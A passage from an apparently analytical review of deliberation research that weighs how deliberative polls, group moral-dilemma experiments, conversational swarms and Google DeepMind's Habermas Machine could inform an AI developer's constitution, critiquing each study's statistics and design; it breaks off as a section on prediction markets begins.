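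Participants then spent seven minutes in one of three ways. Some talked to an AI chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew or were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The researchers told the chatbot to stay neutral and not to push anyone to change their mind. Others answered similar questions in writing, without AI. The rest watched an unrelated video. The table shows how far people moved on a seven-point scale, whatever the direction:

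| Before the discussion | Changed their rating in the first seven minutes | Average movement in that time | Average movement from first to last rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 30.1% | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Writing alone | 23.0% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.24 | 0.79 |

The bottom row provides a retest baseline. About one person in six changed their rating after watching a video unrelated to the policy. The same people's ratings moved by 0.70 on average during the discussion, nearly three times as far as during the video. Discussion itself therefore seems to change ratings, even after everyone has read the same briefing. The experiment can't measure the exact size of this effect, because nobody skipped the discussion and still gave a final rating.

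Participants who reflected with the chatbot changed their views somewhat before the discussion, and then less than the others during it. The three groups finished with almost the same amount of change and no difference in its direction. Opinion moved against facial recognition and Medicaid work requirements, and did not change on public broadcasting. Li and colleagues suggest that thinking through the other side's case beforehand gave people part of the benefit of discussion.

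The discussions themselves did improve. Gemma 4, a language model, scored each message on criteria such as how well people justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments. About 62% of groups that had used the chatbot scored above the typical group that had watched the video. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, and writing alone produced no detectable gain. The scores should be read with some caution because Gemma 4 also guided the reflection, although the researchers checked its scores against another model and a sample of human judgments.

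These results give little reason to add an AI reflection stage for someone who only wants the final ballot numbers. The stage is more useful to a developer who also plans to read the transcripts for reasons and exceptions to put into a constitution. Writing alone looks like a poor substitute for discussion, since it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

### Reasons or a show of hands

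If discussion changes people's answers, the developer still needs to know what in the discussion changes them. The third poll in Goyal and colleagues' study, held in 2021, addresses this question. Its 617 participants, from 38 American colleges and universities, split into 116 groups to discuss eight proposals on political reform, climate and the economy. The researchers used language models to code 6,232 statements for whether the speaker supported the proposal, whether they gave examples or anecdotes, and whether they said anything new.

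The support score was 0 for opposition, 1 for neutral and 2 for support. When a group's average score was one point higher, its members' opinion of the proposal rose by about 1.6 points more on a scale from 0 to 10, after adjusting for their earlier opinions. People who said nothing about a proposal also moved with the speakers in their group, by about 1.2 points. Speakers might have been voicing a change of mind that the briefing had already caused, but that is a much less likely explanation for the people who only listened.

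This pattern looks a lot like herding. The average level of support in a group is close to a headcount of who spoke on each side, and listeners may have followed the majority without finding its arguments any better. But support backed by examples or anecdotes was associated with larger shifts, both among listeners and in the group as a whole, which a headcount wouldn't explain. New points made no detectable difference. The coding doesn't distinguish between people responding to good reasons and people responding just to vivid stories.

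The poll had no control group, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't show cause and effect. Stance was also hard to code. When four people labelled 40 of the statements, they all agreed on only 15, although the model's labels were at least as close to the consensus as a typical person's.

In an experiment, organisers could give some groups only the arguments for and against a proposal, and tell others only how many people supported it. If opinions shifted equally in both kinds of group, a developer would have little reason to treat the final ballot as more considered than a poll that shows a running total.

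### Whether the shifts last

The best evidence on whether changes outlast the final survey comes from an online poll on climate and energy that Fishkin and colleagues held in 2021. It had 962 participants and 661 controls, and used the same automated moderator. Participants changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly in favour of doing more about climate change. Of the 27 questions that most divided the parties, 22 showed significant changes compared with the controls. On many issues, Republican support for action rose from around 35% to 55% or more.

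The researchers returned a year later, shortly before the 2022 congressional elections, and asked which party people wanted to control Congress. Participation had no strong effect overall. But participants who considered climate change more important were more likely to want a Democratic Congress, while the control group showed almost no such link. Compared with people in the control group who gave climate the same importance, participants who rated it the most important issue were about 10% more likely to support a Democratic Congress, and those who still thought it unimportant were 23% less likely to. The researchers found no such effect for crime or the state of democracy, which the groups had not discussed.

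This is good evidence that a weekend's discussion can still affect people a year later. The effect was on how they connected an issue to their vote, which is different from keeping the same opinion on each proposal. One weakness in the comparison is that the researchers grouped people by how important they considered climate change at the end of the year, and deliberation could have changed those answers. Participants who called climate their top issue may therefore have differed from the controls who did, even though the analysis adjusted for party and earlier opinions.

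Public opinion can also change while participants' views stay the same. In Meta's polls, the share of American participants who said AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 49.8% to 54.4% during the 2023 event, and from 38.2% to 47.2% during the 2025 event. Even after deliberating, the 2025 participants were less positive than the 2023 participants had been beforehand. (The Stanford lab's report gives the fall between the two final figures as 9.7 points, but it is 7.2.) The comparison is rough because the two events had different participants and topics, but it suggests that a developer should repeat a poll every year or two instead of relying on the first result.

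Participants became more positive about AI in all ten national samples that the Stanford lab reports from 2023 to 2025. Better information could explain this, but so could briefing materials that favoured AI.

### A public that doesn't exist

Even a lasting change affects only the people who took part. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if participants change their minds, many people outside the room will disagree with the result and won't feel that it represents them. This objection becomes stronger the more deliberation changes participants' views. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that at an earlier event of Fishkin's, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Most Republicans who did not attend would presumably have rejected the view reached on their behalf.

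The chatbot poll produced a smaller case that a developer might really have to decide. American participants chose how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot:

| When the chatbot should say so | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With every reply | 33.6% | 19% |
| Every few questions | 27.2% | 37% |
| When the user first registers | 30.4% | 39% |
| Never | 5.5% | 3% |

A notice with every reply was the most popular answer before deliberation and the least popular, apart from "never", afterwards. A company that followed the later answers would remove a notice that a third of Americans wanted, based on the views of 393 people who had thought about it for a weekend.

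Fishkin and colleagues accept that most people never deliberate like this. Their main reply is that the result is meant to represent what the public would think under good conditions, and that the organisers drew the sample from a public that includes the people left out. This reply explains why the result deserves attention, especially on questions where many people start with no opinion. But it doesn't fully answer Lafont, because predicting that people would agree if they had heard the arguments is different from getting their agreement.

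The researchers also reply that organisers can publish the participants' reasons as well as their conclusions, so that outsiders can judge the arguments for themselves. But they concede that just hearing about other people's deliberations may have little effect on polarised issues, and can even backfire. They therefore prefer to let far more people deliberate, and see the automated moderator as a way to make that affordable. In 2004 Fishkin and Bruce Ackerman proposed a national "Deliberation Day", on which the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before an election.

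For a developer, this dispute matters only when the surveys before and after deliberation point to different rules, as they did on bot notices. In all four countries, large majorities in both surveys wanted chatbots to use past conversations only if users knew about it and could delete them. A constitution can include that rule without appealing to a hypothetical public. Where the surveys differ, the developer could show the participants' main reasons to a fresh sample of users and ask them privately whether they would accept the new rule.

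## Agreeing on one answer: experiments with moral dilemmas

Participants in a deliberative poll can still disagree when the discussion ends, because they vote privately. Juries and puck-based swarms usually have to settle on one answer. To find out whether a joint answer reflects a real change of mind, researchers have people answer the same moral question privately, then together, then privately again.

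Many of these experiments use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track with only one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Psychologists call approving the sacrifice a utilitarian answer, because utilitarianism judges an action by its consequences for everyone. They call refusing it a deontological answer, after theories that put rules such as "do not kill" first. People may give either answer for other reasons.

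### Alone, together and alone again

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, ran two experiments of this kind in Germany, which Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), describes in detail. The first involved 73 people in 16 groups of four or five. Everyone read 16 short stories alone and rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was for the main character to break a moral rule for a greater benefit. Half the stories were sacrificial dilemmas from earlier research. The researchers wrote the other half, which were closer to ordinary life. In one, a journalist hides evidence that a friendly government ordered a murder, because exposing it would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs.

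Each group then discussed eight of the stories, for up to three minutes each, and agreed on a joint rating for each one. The joint ratings averaged 4.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.99 for the private ratings beforehand, a small but statistically clear difference. When people rated all 16 stories alone again, their average returned to where it had started. The average also did not change on the eight stories that each group had not discussed, which served as a retest baseline.

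The second experiment took place on Zoom, with 70 people in 15 groups and eight of the original stories, which the researchers chose for their effect sizes. The average rating was 3.87 alone, 4.11 together and 4.01 alone again. A simple ratio shows how much of the shift remained:

share of the shift that lasts = (private after − private before) / (joint − private before)

This share was close to zero in the first experiment, but 0.14/0.24, or 58%, in the second. Keshmirian and colleagues call the shift short-lived in both experiments. The online results don't establish that, because the final private ratings did not differ significantly from the first private ratings or the joint ones. The experiment was too small to show whether people had kept the change or dropped it.

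### Does a group make rule-breaking less stressful?

The researchers considered three ways discussion might affect the joint answer. If people wanted to look principled in front of others, groups would approve of rule-breaking less than individuals do. If discussion persuaded people, groups would approve more, and their members would continue to do so afterwards. If being in a group made it less distressing to endorse breaking a rule, people would approve more only while they were together. The results of the first experiment fitted this third explanation best, although the researchers had not included it in their preregistered plan.

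The second experiment tested this explanation with an anxiety questionnaire after each stage. As predicted, people were less anxious after the group stage than after the first private one. Their anxiety fell again after the final private stage. If lower anxiety raised approval, approval should have risen further too, but if anything it slipped. The researchers suggest that the calming effect of the group carried over, but don't explain why it didn't affect people's judgments. People may also have become calmer because the stories were familiar. The experiment had no control group that judged the stories alone three times, which would have tested this.

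A follow-up study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, gives another reason to doubt the stress explanation. Someone who approves of pushing the man may care a lot about saving five lives, care little about the rule against killing, or have little reluctance to act. The researchers used a statistical model to separate these tendencies. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no less concerned about rules and no less reluctant to act. If being in a group made rule-breaking less distressing, one would expect groups to care less about the rules.

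Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found a similar shift when language models discussed dilemmas involving direct personal harm, but traced it to a different mechanism from the one in humans. A developer who simulates a public panel with language models could therefore get a shift in the same direction as a human panel's, but with a different cause.

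### Groups that became less willing to sacrifice one person

The shift can also go the other way. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, put the trolley and footbridge dilemmas to 99 young adults and 84 adolescents in China. The participants answered alone and then in groups of three friends or acquaintances, who had to reach a unanimous answer.

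| Would sacrifice one person | Alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, trolley | 45.5% | 35.5% |
| Adults, footbridge | 24.2% | 3.0% |
| Adolescents, trolley | 77.4% | 84.6% |
| Adolescents, footbridge | 54.8% | 60.7% |

Only the adults' change on the footbridge dilemma was statistically significant. Some of that change would have happened even if nobody had reconsidered, because a joint answer tends to exaggerate the majority view. If 24.2% of people would push the man and they form random groups of three, pushers would be the majority in about 15% of groups, or five of the 33. Only one group chose to push, so majority rule alone probably doesn't explain the result.

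Jiang and colleagues point out that their participants said what they would do themselves, while the German participants judged somebody else's action. When adult groups refused to push, they most often blamed the workers for being on the track, and many mentioned legal trouble. Someone judging a character in a story has less reason to worry about being prosecuted. The two studies also differed in country, dilemmas and how well participants knew each other, so the cause remains uncertain.

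Nobody asked the Chinese participants again in private. The 22 adults who gave up pushing rated the group's choice as 1.64 points more moral, on a seven-point scale, than they had rated their own. They had never rated the option of not pushing before the discussion, so the higher rating could mean that they changed their minds or that they had thought not pushing was more moral all along.

A developer therefore can't correct a joint answer for "group utilitarianism" by a fixed amount. Even the direction of the shift may depend on whether people are asked what the chatbot should do or what they would do themselves.

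### Two-minute debates with the option to disagree

*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) studied much larger crowds and let groups report that they had failed to agree. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 3,288 people in groups of three each rated four actions from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable) and gave their confidence in each rating. The groups then had two minutes to discuss each action and write down a joint rating, or an X if they couldn't agree. The organisers told them that agreeing carried no advantage. Everyone then privately rated the actions again.

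The researchers don't state how many debates ended in agreement, but one of their analyses covers 9,498 ratings from groups that agreed and 3,549 from groups that didn't, which implies that about 73% agreed. Agreement may be easier than people think. *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions* (Niella and Hodges, 2020) found that pairs who discussed right and wrong face to face agreed more often than other people expected when they imagined such conversations.

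The table gives the average ratings in Buenos Aires, with the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings varied, in brackets:

| Action | Alone | Joint answer | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings have sex once, using contraception | 2.3 (3.1) | 2.5 (2.7) | 3.0 (3.4) |
| Parents smother a crying baby to save the family from soldiers | 4.1 (3.7) | 4.5 (2.8) | 4.6 (3.5) |
| A couple chooses an abortion at 20 weeks | 5.0 (3.9) | 4.6 (3.5) | 4.7 (4.2) |
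| Researchers delete an apparently self-aware AI that asks them not to | 6.6 (3.4) | 7.2 (2.9) | 6.8 (3.7) |

On all four questions, the joint answers varied less than the first private ratings, but on three of them the final private ratings varied more than the first. Anyone who saw only the joint answers would have thought the crowd had moved closer together. Some of the apparent agreement is automatic, because each joint answer replaces three ratings with one, and groups that wrote an X are left out.

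The average private rating within a group became more extreme about as often as it became less extreme (after 41.1% and 42.5% of debates, respectively), although the moves towards the middle were larger.

Groups agreed more often when the person with the middle rating was confident and the other two were not. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays" and argue that they act as mediators. The middle person's first rating influenced the joint answer most, and its influence grew with their confidence. Groups with evenly spread ratings, such as 0, 5 and 10, were also slightly more likely to agree than lopsided ones, such as 0, 9 and 10. If agreement came mainly from a minority giving in, the lopsided groups should have agreed more often.

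The case for mediation isn't conclusive. A middle rating is also the obvious compromise for people in a hurry, and the answer sheets don't show who persuaded whom. The researchers acknowledge that random changes in people's ratings could explain part of the advantage of evenly spread groups, but chance did not explain the effect of a confident person in the middle. The person in the middle may also hold an extreme view. In a group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10, that person is at 9, well above the average of 6.3, and can pull the joint answer towards an extreme.

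There is better evidence that the discussions changed private answers. Of the people who had started at an extreme, 45.5% changed their rating afterwards, compared with 12.8% in a control group of 98 students who answered unrelated quiz questions instead. The students were younger than most of the crowd, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. People at opposite ends also moved their private ratings towards each other's first ratings, but only in groups that reached agreement. This doesn't prove that reaching a joint answer changed their minds, because people who were already open to persuasion would have been more likely both to agree and to move.

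### Discussion with no joint answer

To isolate the effect of requiring agreement, researchers would need to have some groups hold the same discussion without the requirement. None of the experiments so far did this, but *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences* (Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2026) shows the effect that discussion alone can have. In Lyon, 175 people in groups of five ranked seven ways of dividing money among themselves. The most unequal division gave the richest member €26.50 and the poorest €1.50. The most equal gave everyone €11, but the total was €5 lower. The middle member got €11 in every case, and so could judge impartially.

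Everyone ranked the options privately, discussed them in a ten-minute written chat, and ranked them privately again. They then ranked them a third time for a new group with whom they had not talked. The share who preferred the equal split went from 46% to 65% and then back to 55%. The researchers also scored each full ranking from 0 (least egalitarian) to 1 (most egalitarian):

| Position in the group | Before | After the chat | With a new group | Share of the shift that lasted |
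|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two richest members | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 26% |
| Middle member | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 89% |

The two poorest members favoured equality from the start and changed little. Ferreira and colleagues attribute most of the richest members' shift to a bond with the people they had just talked to, and the middle members' shift to arguments and to comparing themselves with others. But the chat may have added little to the lasting change. In a separate group of 65 people, who saw each other's first choices and then wrote down arguments alone, the 13 middle members' average score rose from 0.56 to 0.74, about as large a lasting rise as the chat produced.

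The richest members' answers show that a private re-survey can come too early. They made their second choices in private, with no need to agree, yet most of the shift disappeared when they faced strangers. Their second choices may have been sincere, since many people would give up more for someone they had just met than for a stranger. But a developer writing rules for millions of users needs to know what people want for strangers.

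In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe compared groups that had to agree unanimously with groups that decided by median vote. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, which appears to be a later version of the same study, 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Groups moved towards a fair split under both rules, but the shift vanished when people decided alone again. A group's decision may therefore not reflect what its members privately want, even when they vote instead of having to agree unanimously.

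Lasting changes can also follow joint decisions. In *Social deliberation systematically shifts resource allocation decisions*, 322 people chose how to divide resources among others, then either reflected alone or talked in pairs. Discussion drew attention to how the worst-off person would fare. Suppose one option gives three people 3 units each and another gives them 4, 6 and 9. Someone who chose the first out of concern for the poorest may realise that the second gives even the poorest person more. Ueshima (2019) calls the shifts long-lasting in a poster on the same research. The change may have lasted because an argument like this still applies after the conversation ends.

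### When only the joint answer is on record

These experiments suggest that a group can reach the same joint answer whether its members have changed their views or only compromised. Suppose three people privately rate how much moral commentary a chatbot's reply should contain, giving 0, 5 and 10, and then agree on 5. If their private ratings afterwards are 4, 5 and 6, the discussion probably changed their views. If they are 0, 5 and 10 again, the 5 was a compromise that depended on the setting, and two of the three still want something quite different. A method that records only the joint answer, whether from a swarm or a statement that an AI system drafts for the group, gives the same result in both cases.

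A constitution may still need a compromise, since people who disagree have to use the same model. But the developer should present it as a rule people were willing to accept, and check privately that they were. In the second group, the people at 0 and 10 might both accept a 5, or might have agreed to it only because their two minutes were up.

Groups also need a way to report that they can't agree. If the organisers in Buenos Aires had insisted on a number, about a quarter of the debates would have produced a joint answer that at least one member had been unwilling to give.

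## AI go-betweens in large conversations

The groups in the dilemma experiments had three to five members, close to the limit for a real conversation. Rosenberg (2025), in *Collective Superintelligence*, puts the best size at about 4 to 7 people. At 10 or 12, the members deliver a series of monologues, and above 15 or 20, one person is in effect presenting to the rest. In a six-minute spoken discussion, six people can speak for a minute each, but 48 people would get seven and a half seconds each. Typing lets everyone contribute at once but leaves them with too much to read. If 48 people in one chat room each send a message every 90 seconds, a new message appears about every two seconds.

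Deliberative polls get round this by splitting people into small groups, but an argument that changes minds in one group may never reach the others. Researchers have tried two ways of using AI to connect people on a larger scale. In a conversational swarm, people chat in small rooms and AI agents carry points from room to room. With an AI mediator, people write to a language model instead of talking to each other, and the model drafts a statement for the whole group.

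### How a conversational swarm works

Unanimous AI, the company behind the puck-based swarm, runs conversational swarms on a platform called Thinkscape. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2023), in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enhances Groupwise Deliberation*, describe an early version:

1. The software divides participants into text-chat rooms of about 4 to 7 people.
2. Every 45 to 65 seconds, an AI agent in each room picks out new suggestions, points for and against earlier ones, and how strongly people seem to feel about them.
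3. Another agent voices that summary in a neighbouring room. It can mention which room the point came from or present it in the first person, as if it were a member's own view. Organisers tell participants at the start that the agents repeat what people have said elsewhere.
4. A language model reads the chat and scores each person's support for each answer from −3 to +3. Anyone who hasn't mentioned an answer gets a 0 for it. The answer with the highest average score wins.

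The result depends on what people type and how forcefully, because nobody votes. Suppose ten people discuss moral commentary. Four want the chatbot to stay silent and argue for it strongly, scoring +3 each. Six want a brief mention of the drawbacks, but only three of them say so, mildly, and score +2 each. Averaged over all ten people, silence wins by 1.2 to 0.6, although most of them wanted the brief mention. The researchers checked the model's labels by hand and called them highly accurate, but gave no error rate. They used GPT-3.5. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it still couldn't score views that people didn't type.

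*Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective version. The software tracks which points each room has heard and passes on only new ones, choosing those most likely to challenge the room's prevailing opinion. This should work against herding, because a room that leans one way keeps hearing the case for the other. But participants also see a live graph of support, which first covers their own room, then adds one or two others, and finally includes everyone. The company says this gradual widening reduces social influence. The study had no groups without the graph, so it can't show whether that works.

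### What the swarm studies measured

The 2023 study with 48-person groups measured participation and satisfaction. Two groups each spent six minutes on each of two questions, about which jobs AI puts most at risk and what the biggest risk from AI is. One group used an ordinary chat room for the first question and the swarm for the second, and the other did the reverse. People in the swarm wrote 46% more messages and 51% more text. They also took part more evenly. The researchers compared the people near the top of the range (the 90th percentile) with those near the bottom (the 10th), and found that the ratio between them was 37% higher in the ordinary chat when measured by text and 13% higher when measured by messages. (The paper also calls the first figure a 37% decrease in the swarm, but a ratio that is 37% higher in one place is 27% lower in the other.)

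Only the second group answered the satisfaction survey, in which 65% preferred the swarm and 67% felt more heard there. Both groups answered the same questions in different formats, so the researchers could have compared the groups' conclusions, but the paper covers how much people wrote and how they felt about the experience.

Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2023), in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights*, studied something closer to political opinion. They asked 81 Republican voters in 15 rooms which of six candidates the American public would support most. The question called for a forecast of other people's preferences, though many of the participants' arguments were about their own. In six minutes the participants produced 410 reasons, including 206 that favoured Ron DeSantis and 54 that opposed him. According to the software, about 60 people supported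 him at the start and 55 at the end.

The list of reasons is useful because a puck-based swarm doesn't produce one. But the session had no survey or control group, and the software estimated the starting figure from the first messages, when people had already begun to see what others in their room thought. The study also can't measure accuracy, since the public never chose among just those six in a poll or election.

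*Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI* (2025) reports a study by Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, working with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Two groups of about 75 people thought up new uses for traffic cones and toilet plungers. Each group spent 12 minutes in a swarm and 12 minutes in a single chat room, in opposite orders. The study measured only satisfaction, and nobody rated the ideas. Of the 147 people who filled in the survey, 75% preferred the swarm overall, and more than 80% said it made them feel more heard and gave them more ownership of the results.

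A single 75-person chat room is also a weak baseline. Fifteen separate rooms of five, with no AI agents, would also have given everyone more chance to speak, and might have been just as popular. Neither this study nor the one with 48-person groups made that comparison, so the benefits could come entirely from the small rooms.

The 2026 study measured forecasting accuracy. Over 12 weeks, groups of 25 to 30 basketball fans discussed 56 professional games for five minutes each and predicted which team would do better than the bookmakers' points spread. Six discussions ended too evenly to count. The groups got 31 of the other 50 right, or 62%, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time. On the prediction market Polymarket, the favoured team was right 54.8% of the time. (That percentage can't come from 50 whole games, and the paper doesn't explain it.)

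The company's headline comparison with Polymarket is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the 12 forecasts with the least conversation, of which the groups got only 5 right. Leaving them out raises the swarm's score to 68.4%, which the paper compares with Polymarket's 54.8% for the whole set (*p* = 0.062). The paper doesn't report Polymarket's record on the remaining 38 games. The same kind of test on all 50 forecasts gives *p* ≈ 0.2, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

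This study collected a private prediction from each person before every discussion. The 43 people who made at least 12 predictions were right 52% of the time on average. But the paper doesn't report how often the majority of these private predictions was right, so it can't show that the discussions produced more accurate predictions than a simple majority vote would have. Participants also gave no private predictions after the discussions.

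None of these studies compares the values a swarm elicits with those from a survey of the same people. The company has compared swarms with surveys on other kinds of question. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023), 241 people estimated how many gumballs were in a jar. The swarm's error was 12%, against 25% for the combined survey answers. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), swarms picking fantasy football players did better than 66% of the people who answered a survey. The newest experiment, *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), is about predicting baseball games. All of these tasks have answers that can be checked, so the results are weak evidence of how swarms handle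 values.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's AI mediator takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works like a human mediator who meets each side in private before proposing a settlement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in total. A typical round involves five people and takes about 15 minutes:

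1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving their opinion and their reasons, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. The software holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings, and the leading drafts go to the participants.
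5. The participants rank these drafts themselves. They then privately write criticisms of the winner.
6. The machine uses the criticisms to write new drafts, which the participants rank again. Finally, they choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The voting rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote and uses only the order of people's preferences. An earlier version of the system could add up how strongly each person was predicted to like a draft, or consider only the least satisfied person. Tessler and colleagues (2026) share Arrow's doubts about comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and warn that adding up those strengths may reward people who exaggerate. A conversational swarm, by contrast, gives more weight to people who seem more convinced.

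To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This is a modest lead over people who had some training and were offered a bonus but weren't professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

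The criticisms improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the original about two-thirds of the time. They might have favoured it because they had worked on it, so another 245 people wrote criticisms and then judged revisions that either used or ignored their criticisms. These participants preferred the revisions that used their criticisms.

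### Whether private opinions moved

Participants also rated their position on each issue in private, before and after the whole session. Tessler and colleagues used these ratings to measure how divided each group was:

group agreement = percentage on the larger side − percentage on the smaller side

Among 1,692 people in 349 groups, average agreement rose by about 8 points. A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one. One person switching to the larger side therefore adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In one of the three sets, the share of groups on the same side of an issue rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

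A comparison group of 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of seeing group statements, and their agreement did not change. This suggests that working on a joint statement helped bring these groups together, and that reading other people's reasons was not enough. The students in Zurich who saw each other's estimates did converge, but they were looking for a correct number. The effect of joint statements may not depend on AI, since an exploratory analysis found that groups also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement.

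Participants reported that their view had moved towards the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had not changed in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the paragraph they had written themselves. This suggests that, besides persuading people, the statements gave some participants better words for an opinion they already held. For a developer drafting principles, better wording may be as valuable as a change of mind, and it is less open to the objection that the process altered the values it was supposed to record.

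The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Every group discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Separate groups moving the same way is better evidence than one group converging, although all of them had the same AI mediator. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the mediator's statements explained the shifts. These results were exploratory and had no control group. Participants gave their final ratings straight after each session, so it isn't known whether the changes lasted a month.

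### Critics and successors

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system puts too much emphasis on agreement, keeps each participant in a private space, and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related point that Habermas did not want discussion organised around reaching consensus.

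Tessler and colleagues' partial answer is that common ground need not be a shared belief, since a statement can record that a group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another. But the machine selects drafts that it predicts people will rank highly, so a frank description of a disagreement is selected only if it is likely to rank well. A developer who wants to find out what people think should probably ask for such descriptions explicitly.

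Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised another criticism of the study in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they worry that participants may have accepted the group statements because they thought the AI was objective, without understanding that its designers had chosen how to rank the drafts and tune the models. The participants did know that an algorithm had written the statements. Researchers could test the objection by telling some participants that a statement came from an AI and others that the same statement came from a person.

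Later projects give AI more of the work. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that an AI mediator saves effort for organisers but not for participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so it has AI representatives deliberate for them. People's time no longer limits the deliberation, but they lose the experience of meeting an objection and reconsidering. If a representative changes position, someone has to ask the person it represents whether they would have done the same.

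*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) tests delegation on questions close to those in a constitution. Each participant went through three processes, in random order, on topics in AI safety. In one, a single AI agent interviewed the person and wrote a policy. In another, a panel of AI agents deliberated, and in the third, the person joined the discussion directly. The researchers predicted in advance that people would be least satisfied with the single agent and most satisfied with direct discussion. Satisfaction differed significantly across the three processes. Ratings of procedural fairness also differed significantly, except between the panel and direct discussion.

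That is useful to a developer who can't afford live sessions, but people can be satisfied with a policy that misstates their values. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such systems by the quality of the deliberation, not by user satisfaction.

### What participants see and what the AI can leave out

The two designs give the AI different kinds of control:

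| | Conversational swarm | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What a participant reads | Messages from their own room, points brought in by an agent and, in the 2026 version, a graph of support | Drafts of a group statement, but nobody else's opinion |
| What the AI selects | Which points leave a room and where they go | What goes into the drafts and which drafts people see |
| How the group's answer emerges | A model estimates support from the chat | Participants rank the drafts they are shown |
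| Private answers | Taken before discussion in the 2026 study, but no final ballot | Opinions, rankings, and ratings before and after |

Omissions are easier to catch with the Habermas Machine than in a swarm, because participants can see whether the draft leaves out their point and complain in the next step. In a swarm, people can't see whether the agent passed their point on, or how accurately. However, they can hear and question the people in their own room directly, while Habermas Machine participants depend on the AI for everything they learn about the others.

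Neither design makes it easy to tell how many people hold a view. In a swarm, one person's argument can reach a dozen rooms, each time relayed by an agent that sounds like a member. The only way for people in those rooms to check whether it came from one person or thirty is to look at the graph, which shows support for answers but not for arguments. Similarly, a statement from the mediator could include a sentence on a point that only one person made.

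The mediator also relies on predictions of how each person would rank the drafts. As Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, these may be less accurate for people who express themselves less clearly or write in non-standard English. The real vote corrects some of these errors, but people can't vote for a draft that was eliminated in the simulated election, even if they would have preferred it.

These problems grow with the size of the group. The Habermas Machine's published tests used groups of about five, and Tessler and colleagues warn that with thousands of people it might produce short, bland statements that nobody objects to. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries of 1,000 opinions represented minority opinions less well than others. Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers, though they haven't yet tested this. A thousand people could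 sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine could then look for agreement among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. People could compare their own table's statement with the one above it to find the level at which a point disappeared.

The lack of a final ballot in conversational swarms would be much easier to fix. Asking each person for a private answer before and after the chat would take a minute or two, and would show whether the software's estimate of support matches what people say they want. A developer could also give everyone the same survey, randomly assign them to connected rooms, unconnected rooms or an AI mediator, and survey them again a few weeks later. If people in the connected and unconnected rooms gave the same private answers, the agents that carry points between rooms would have had no effect on those answers,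 though they might still have collected useful reasons.

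## Betting instead of voting: prediction markets

In most of the methods described so far, a participant who gives a careless or insincere answer usually loses nothing. In a prediction market, people who are wrong lose money to people who are right, so traders have a reason to think hard and act on what they believe. (Some markets use play money, prizes or a leaderboard instead.) But somebody has to be able to tell who was right, which is a problem when the question is about values.

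### How trades become a price

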